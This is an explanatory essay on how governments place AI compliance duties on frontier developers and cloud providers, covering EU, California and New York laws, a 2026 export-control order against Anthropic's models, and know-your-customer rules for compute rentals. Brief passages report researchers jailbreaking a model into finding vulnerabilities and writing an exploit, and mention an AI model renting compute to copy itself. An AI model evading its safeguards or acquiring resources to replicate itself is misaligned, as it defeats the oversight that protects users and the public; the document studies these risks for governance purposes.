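# How states can justify making AI developers and cloud providers secure compliance with AI rules

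## What are indirect compliance duties, and whom do they bind?

An indirect compliance duty is a legal duty that a government places on one person or firm in order to make someone else obey a rule. Airlines, for example, must check who their passengers are, keep records, and refuse boarding for certain violations. Banks must verify their customers and keep records so that criminals find it harder to move money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats both as precedents for artificial intelligence (AI). Private firms build the most capable AI systems, often on computers rented from other private firms, so a government that wants its AI rules obeyed has to work through these firms.

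The practice extends well beyond airports and banks. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes public mandates under which Facebook monitors the privacy safeguards of app developers, Citibank audits call centers for deceptive sales practices, and Exxon reviews the environmental standards of offshore oil platforms. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott and Levi-Faur, 2017) adds a third party, the regulatory intermediary, to the usual scholarly picture of a rule-maker and a rule-taker. In the cases that matter for AI, the intermediary is a private body that helps a regulator apply rules to someone else. If it can withhold something the rule-breaker needs, such as a bank account or a seat on a plane, it is also a gatekeeper.

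### The actors and their machines

Four actors matter for AI. The state, meaning the government of a country, makes and enforces rules. (US states such as California and New York also make AI law.) A frontier developer is a firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though laws define this group differently. A compute provider owns computing hardware and makes it available for AI work, usually by renting it out as a cloud service. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud serve most developers. The provider's customer is whoever rents the hardware, which may be a frontier developer, a university lab, an insurance company or a shell company.

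One firm can fill several of these roles. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) divide the path from chip maker to end user into seven stages and find Google at four of them: it rents out computers, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs applications built on them. They advise lawmakers to regulate the role, whoever fills it. Heim and colleagues apply the same principle to developers that train on their own machines. Otherwise a firm could avoid a check on cloud customers by calling its use internal.

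The firms use this hardware to train models and to run them. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Later stages teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Running the finished model for users is called inference. At the frontier, both activities require data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, and many developers rent them because the upfront cost is so high.

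Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

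Lawmakers are concerned about what a model can do, but they use compute as a proxy because it is easy to measure. That proxy may be getting less reliable. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

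### First-order and second-order duties

In *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, the philosopher Simon Caney (2016) sets out the possible responses when people fail to do their part. He gives the example of a university lecturer who leaves her share of the exam scripts unmarked. A colleague could mark them in addition to his own, or somebody could change the incentives so that people are less likely to leave their scripts unmarked in future.

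A first-order duty is a duty about one's own conduct, such as an academic's duty to mark their own exam scripts. In AI, the obvious first-order duty is not to expose other people to undue risk. A second-order duty is a duty to get others to comply with their first-order duties, such as a head of department's duty to make sure everyone marks. The distinction comes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, and Caney brought it into the debate on climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* gives carbon taxes and mandatory regulations as ways for a government to act on a second-order duty. The entry also separates a positive form of the duty, which requires active steps, from a negative form, which only forbids hindering others' compliance. A cloud company that helped a customer disguise the customer's activities would breach the negative form even if nobody had asked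 the company to check anything.

In the exam case, the head of department might also tell the exams office to report any lecturer who has not returned her scripts by Friday, and to hold back her next batch of teaching materials until she does. The exams office has no scripts to mark, but it would now have a duty whose purpose is to get lecturers to mark theirs.

The same chain exists in AI regulation, starting with the state. On the view under examination, the state owes it to people to secure compliance with rules that protect them. Philosophers have grounded responsibilities of this kind in an agent's role, its capacity to act and several other things, and it is debatable whether any of those grounds fits AI. The state acts on its duty by placing legal duties on firms. Some of these concern only the firm's own conduct. Others, called indirect compliance duties, require the firm to secure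 a third party's compliance.

A second-order duty of the state therefore does not always produce an indirect duty for a firm. When a legislature orders developers to test their own models and fines those that don't, the state is getting others to comply, but the developers' duty is direct. So someone can accept the case for state action on AI while rejecting the case for making one firm watch another.

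Developers have direct duties concerning their own models and indirect duties concerning their users. SB 53, for instance, directly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An indirect duty might require a developer to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, suspend the account behind them or report it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that developers' duties should not wholly replace those of the businesses that use their models, because there is often such a business between the developer and the harm, and it decides what the model may do in its own offices and keeps the evidence afterwards.

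A cloud provider's duties under AI rules are mostly indirect, because its customers do the training. Some are direct, including guarding a data center against theft. That case is less clear because the duty also prevents someone else's crime, but a provider that leaves its data center unsecured has failed in its own conduct. The other duties Heim and colleagues propose for providers (keeping records, verifying, and in some cases enforcing) are aimed at the customer.

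Cloud providers give the state a source of information separate from the developer. Heim and colleagues argue that this matters because much current oversight relies on AI companies' reports about themselves, and the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. Curl and Rozenshtein add two practical advantages. Cloud companies bill by use, so they already measure how much computing each customer consumes, and they can cut a customer off immediately, much as a bank freezes an account.

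### A training run on 20,000 chips

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 AI chips from a cloud provider to train a new model. The country where both firms operate forbids training runs above 10^26 operations unless the developer has first published a safety plan that lists the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53, the nearest real law, requires large developers to publish a framework but does not make publication a condition of starting a run.

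Whether the imagined law applies at all depends on a sum. Let each chip perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a round figure chosen for the arithmetic. Then

20,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 8 × 10^18 operations per second,

and the run reaches 10^26 operations after 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. If the developer books the chips for 150 days, it needs a plan. If it books them for 100 days it stops at about 7 × 10^25 and needs none, unless it later trains the same model further and the law, like SB 53, adds the later rounds to the total. Those later rounds could take place on another provider's machines.

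The state would have to define what counts as a plan, name an agency to receive and read it, and set a penalty. These steps matter because, as Curl and Rozenshtein warn, requirements may go unenforced where no agency has the legal powers, expertise and budget to pursue violators.

The law could require the developer to write the plan, publish it before training begins, follow it and count its operations honestly. These are all direct duties. The developer would take on indirect duties later, once it sold access to the finished model and became responsible for its users' conduct.

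The law could require the developer, as the provider's customer, to give its real name, say what the chips are for, and not split the run between two providers to keep each part under the threshold. The case is harder if the customer named on the contract is a shell company, or a reseller that rents 20,000 chips and sublets them in small lots.

The provider's duties could be light or heavy. A know-your-customer duty would require it to verify who is renting, keep records and sometimes report to the state. The law could go further and require it to ask for the published plan before switching on the chips, or to notify the agency when a run without a plan approaches the threshold. The heaviest duties would require it to refuse the booking, or to stop a run already under way that had cost the customer millions of dollars. The provider could quickly check that a plan exists, but checking that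 the developer is following it would probably require looking inside the customer's work.

### Three neighboring ideas

Second-order duties are different from what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "secondary rules". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains, Hart's primary rules tell people what to do or not do, while his secondary rules are about the primary rules: how to recognize a valid one, how to change one, and how to determine that someone has broken one. The rule that lets California's legislature pass a statute is secondary in this sense. A cloud provider's duty to check its customers tells the firm how to act and concerns other people's conduct rather than other rules, so it is a primary rule. *The agents of justice* (Hickey, Meijers and colleagues, 2021) uses "secondary" differently, for a responsibility to comply with institutions, to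 make others comply or to pick up the slack for them, which is closer to O'Neill than to Hart.

Voluntary commitments also differ from indirect compliance duties, because they aren't legally binding. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies each adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone, but no law would stop it from changing its mind. A law can, however, make a company's own commitments binding. Under SB 53, as Curl and Rozenshtein report, California's attorney general can sue a developer for failing to follow its own published framework, with damages of up to $1 million. The developer still writes much of the framework but has a legal duty to follow it, though that duty is direct rather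 than indirect.

Delegation is the hardest of these to distinguish from an indirect duty. A state delegates when it hands over some of its own power to decide, for example by letting a private institute determine which models are safe enough to sell. An indirect duty gives a provider work to do but, in the simple case, no such power. The state has already decided that the 20,000-chip run needs a published plan, and the provider checks whether there is one. Some indirect duties, however, do involve a degree of delegation. If the law told the provider to turn away customers whose plans were "inadequate", and left it to work out what that meant, a private company would be making a decision that most people would expect a public body to make.

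### By what right, and by what means

A state has the power to make the two firms in the example cooperate, but it needs authority to place such duties on them. Authority is a right to impose duties by command, while power is only the ability to coerce. In Hart's example, a gunman orders someone to hand over her money, and she is obliged to pay but has no obligation to. A state that owes its people protection from dangerous AI must still show that this gives it authority over a cloud company that has broken no rule. Other countries may also have a claim in the matter. Under due diligence obligations in international law, a state must take reasonable measures against harm by actors under its control, whether or not harm follows.

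Lawyers commonly judge the means a state uses by proportionality: a measure must serve a legitimate aim, be able to achieve it, burden no one more than needed, and do more good than harm. A state could be justified in requiring a provider to name the customer behind an order for 20,000 chips, but not in requiring it to read that customer's code.

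## What do current rules require of frontier developers?

Frontier developers have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and will have them in New York from January 1, 2027. Broadly, all three laws require a developer to find out whether its model could cause a disaster, take steps to prevent one, and tell the public or the government what it has done. The US federal government has no comparable statute. It has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, but in June 2026 it used export controls to force two models off the market.

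The main terms of the three statutes, as they apply to the largest developers, are these:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^25 operations of training compute, or a decision by the European Commission | More than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents, keep it secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish transparency reports, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
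| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (Code of Practice) | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
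| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI, but it has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two tiers. A developer that trains a model with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. A model trained with at least 10^25 operations is placed in the "systemic risk" tier, meaning that it is capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this tier. The developer with 20,000 rented chips would reach 10^25 operations in about two weeks, compared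 with 145 days for the Californian threshold.

In the upper tier, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. According to European Commission guidance, it must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. The systemic risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, as well as the weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that concern US legislators.

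The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

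For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Its AI Office used the time to collect information and hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Office gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

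The EU amended the Act just before this date but did not change the date. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later. The main change for frontier developers is who supervises them. If one company makes both a model and a product built on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office is now solely responsible for overseeing the product too, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

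### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected partly that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, which also applies only to the largest models but requires far less of their developers.

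SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and to review that framework every year. The law defines a catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators, but they must disclose whether they did. They also may not punish employees who report serious dangers. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, a year earlier than CSIS states.

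The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which the law fully applies, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation. The fine would hardly matter to OpenAI or Google, which means much of the law's deterrent effect has to come from publicity and the prospect of fines for repeated violations.

Earlier versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act were stricter than the final law. One required outside evaluations and protected whistleblowers. Another covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments to follow, and the final text includes none of these provisions. It is close to SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates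 an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has since approved a similar bill, SB 315, which does require outside evaluations.

The higher American threshold makes a large difference to coverage, at least on paper. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. On those estimates the EU's strictest rules would cover about eighteen models and California's only three. (It is a separate question whether either threshold still picks out the most dangerous models.)

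### The attempt to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard in place of these state laws. It mainly argues that 50 different regimes would burden American companies and slow them down in competition with China. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

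In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order did not repeal any state law, and a president cannot do so alone. A court has to strike the law down or Congress has to override it, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national law that would displace existing and future state rules. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, followed. It would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

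CSIS instead sees the states' experience as a possible model for a national law. The most demanding state bills have failed, and the modest ones that passed resemble one another and the safety practices that leading companies already follow. The case for displacing state laws is also weaker for frontier rules than for AI rules in general, because a developer that has written a framework for California has done most of the work for New York. But the complaint about a patchwork of state laws has some merit, since California and New York set different reporting deadlines and Illinois also requires an audit.

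### From voluntary testing to an export-control order

While the administration was trying to remove state rules, it began to worry about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to Mythos in April 2026. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government was considering an order to make sure such models were safe before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

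A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing planned for May 21. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he told reporters the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to get in the way of that.

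He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, directs the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. It also directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its early release to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, instead describe the 30 days as running up to the public release, which may come later.

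The order has no penalty for a developer that declines. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House had said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because that would chill free speech and innovation.

Anthropic released two new models on June 9. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was open to everyone. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals in the country as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic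 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers.

The government cited national security. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models, that is, trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Their evidence included a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns, calling it "recklessness". Bove cites a Politico report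 that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing special. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports testing older and weaker models on the same material. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If that is right, the order kept very little capability from attackers, because they could have used models that stayed online. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment.

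On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked to protect both America's lead in AI and its security. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, access to their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests.

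*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the voluntary framework was ready by its August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

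In the meantime, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed another voluntary agreement on September 29. Under this accord, the companies will set up internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

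### Is this licensing in practice?

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until the government approves it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the United States now has such a system for frontier AI in all but name. His best evidence besides the Anthropic order is what happened to OpenAI. On June 26, two weeks after that order, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad release by July 8. No law had required OpenAI to wait, but the Anthropic order had just shown what could happen to a company that refused a government request.

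Conner overstates the conflict in the legal text by calling the June 12 order a stark contradiction of Executive Order 14409. The executive order's disclaimer covers only the section that creates the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The government could therefore promise not to build a licensing system under the executive order and still block a model under older law. For developers, however, the older law changes what "voluntary" means, because declining the framework no longer guarantees that they can release a model when they like.

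Two cases within a month are still weak evidence of a lasting system. Both delays were also shorter than the 30 days in the order. Anthropic's users lost access for 19 days, and OpenAI's broad launch was delayed about 12 days. The government could settle much of the argument by publishing the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that, until it does, outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The question about sharing matters in practice because a British government institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

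Secrecy also makes abuse easier. Conner imagines the administration accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the published rules would prevent it. Others have been more favorable. Before the export controls, Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the executive order a step in the right direction and welcomed that it was voluntary, though he worried that it was vague.

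The critics mostly accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. They object that the government used a power with no published test, and did so by letter without giving detailed reasons. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. A separate question is whether a government may lawfully use the kind of informal pressure OpenAI described.

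### The developer's own conduct, and other people's

Most of the duties in the three statutes are direct: a developer could breach them before a single customer had used its model.

Some duties concern other people's compliance, though the laws rarely describe them that way. The clearest European example is Article 53 of the AI Act, which requires a developer to give businesses that build products on its model enough information to understand what the model can do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. This is a mild form of indirect compliance duty, because the developer has to help these businesses obey the law but doesn't have to check whether they do.

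The duty to reduce risk goes further, because many of the disasters that legislators fear would begin with a user, such as someone who wants help making a pathogen. A developer can train its model to refuse, but it may also need to monitor conversations and close accounts. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect jailbreaks. SB 53 binds a developer to its published framework, so a developer that promises there to suspend users who seek help with biological weapons has a legal duty to police them. Security measures similarly extend to contractors, because a company can't protect a model from theft without controlling what people with access to it can do.

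The June 12 order made Anthropic much more directly responsible for its users. The company had to exclude foreigners, most of whom had done nothing wrong, because some of them might misuse the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that developers and their customers now need to consider controls for checking users' nationality. Banks are used to such checks, but Anthropic had no system for them, so the order cut off every American user as well.

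None of the three statutes expressly requires developers to verify who their users are. SB 1047 would have imposed know-your-customer duties on both developers and the companies that rent them computing power. According to CSIS, the EU's legislators never seriously considered adding such duties to the AI Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place no duties on compute providers.

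## What do current rules require of cloud and compute providers?

Cloud companies in the United States and the European Union have no general legal duty to find out who is renting their AI chips, or what for. The biggest exception is a US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials and researchers have proposed broader checks on customers since 2021, but none has become binding.

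### Proposals from 2021 to 2024

The first proposal was about hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting American companies' servers to launch attacks, then moving on before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules making cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Commerce would also be able to ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or from particular countries. The order bound only the department, so companies would have no new duties until Commerce wrote the rules.

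The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers had no obligation to check their customers' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending know-your-customer duties to AI compute providers, covering any customer who rents more than a set amount of compute, measured in total operations. Providers could calculate the total from their billing records, without looking at a customer's data or code. They would report customers who matched a risk profile written by the government, and refuse service where the government told them to.

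Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. Renting out computing power leaves the United States with more control than selling chips, because a cloud company can end a rental at any moment but an exporter can't take back a chip it has shipped. A ban would also take business from American companies and encourage China to build its own supply. Another reason they gave for checking customers' identities was that a customer might be an AI model acquiring computing power to copy itself.

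In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to add AI training to the rules it was planning. Commerce published its proposal in January 2024. It covered American cloud companies and the foreign firms that resell their services, and would have required a report whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It did not apply to American customers. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. He did not revoke his own 2021 order at the time, so the identity checks still had a legal basis, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

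California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to American customers as well. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to ask what the customer wanted the machines for and judge whether the customer intended to train such a model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

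| | Customers covered | Information to collect | Reports to government | Power to cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign | Identity, payment source, contact details, internet addresses | None routinely; the provider keeps records | Accounts that Commerce bans or restricts |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Anyone above a compute threshold | Identity and amount of compute used | Customers matching a high-risk profile | Customers the government names |
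| Commerce proposal (2024) | Foreign, including the real owners of an account | Much as in the 2021 order | Yearly certification; certain foreign training runs | Accounts that Commerce bans or restricts |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Anyone renting enough to train a covered model | Identity, payment source, purpose, internet addresses | Records for the attorney general on request, kept for seven years | Everything the customer uses to train or run models |

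SB 1047 required operators to be able to shut a customer down but did not say when they had to. It also counted machines as a cluster only if their theoretical capacity was at least 10^20 operations a second. If the 20,000 rented chips in the earlier example were Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, their theoretical capacity would be about 2 × 10^19 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A data center with only those chips would not have been covered, even though its customer would pass 10^26 operations in 145 days.

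### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, decided in 2009 that renting out a chip does not count as exporting it, and repeated that position in 2014. As a result, export controls did not stop data centers from serving customers in countries to which the chips could not be exported, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

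*Remote Access Security Act*, an account by the data center contractor Introl, describes a deal giving the Chinese technology company Tencent the use of 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips near Osaka. The Japanese provider, Datasection, would receive more than $1.2 billion over three years.

The new rule adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. It covers exporting advanced chips, re-exporting them, and transferring them within a foreign country. Anyone doing any of these needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

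The rule is not a ban. BIS will judge each application case by case, according to the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It also exempts commercial recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social networks use, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. (The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order uses that term in place of AI.)

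Section 744.24 applies to data centers "wherever located", and whether it covers a customer depends on where that customer has its headquarters. Early coverage by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the affected data centers as being in embargoed countries.

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out, so a chip exporter can't protect itself by not asking questions.

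### What 12 million units means

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of a chip's speed that BIS introduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. TPP counts how many trillions of these steps a chip can do each second, doubles the figure because each step contains two operations, and multiplies it by the length of the numbers in bits:

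TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. The threshold therefore comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough, and the 15,000 in the Tencent deal come to about 45 times the threshold.

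This is far below what a developer needs for frontier training. At the 400 trillion useful operations a second assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and over ten years to reach California's 10^26. The low figure makes more sense because BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips at a time. But the rule will also cover many customers who could not train a frontier model, including companies that only want to run an existing one. Small users will still fall below the threshold. Introl mentions that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on Amazon cloud servers with restricted Nvidia chips, which would not pay for anything close to 760 chips for long.

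A provider can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the total includes "linked data centers", meaning sites networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is allowed, but if the two are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the provider needs a license. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects the method of adding up TPP to be a major subject of public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027.

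### How exporters' duties reach tenants

The duty to get a license formally falls first on whoever ships the chips. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker is about to send 2,000 H100s to a data center in Malaysia. It has to consider whether more than 760 of them will serve Chinese companies. The server maker has no contract with the data center's tenants and can't see who they are, so it asks the operator. The operator has to ask its tenants, and any tenant that is a reseller has to ask its own customers. At each step, someone also has to find out who owns the companies involved.

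BIS relies partly on commercial pressure, but its rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Data center operators can also need a license themselves. If a Malaysian data center first rents its chips to local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator has to apply for a license even if it had no part in the original export.

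This amounts to a know-your-customer duty, but a less specific one than Commerce proposed in 2024, when it planned to tell cloud companies which details to collect. Compliance with § 744.24 depends on whether a company knew, or should have suspected, who was using the chips, so each company has to decide how much checking is enough. A cautious operator will probably check more than the law requires, or turn away customers whose ownership is hard to establish.

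Exporters had some preparation for this because, since November 2023, they have needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated that requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In response, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to examine their customers' corporate structure. The November rule extends this inquiry to the chip buyer's tenants.

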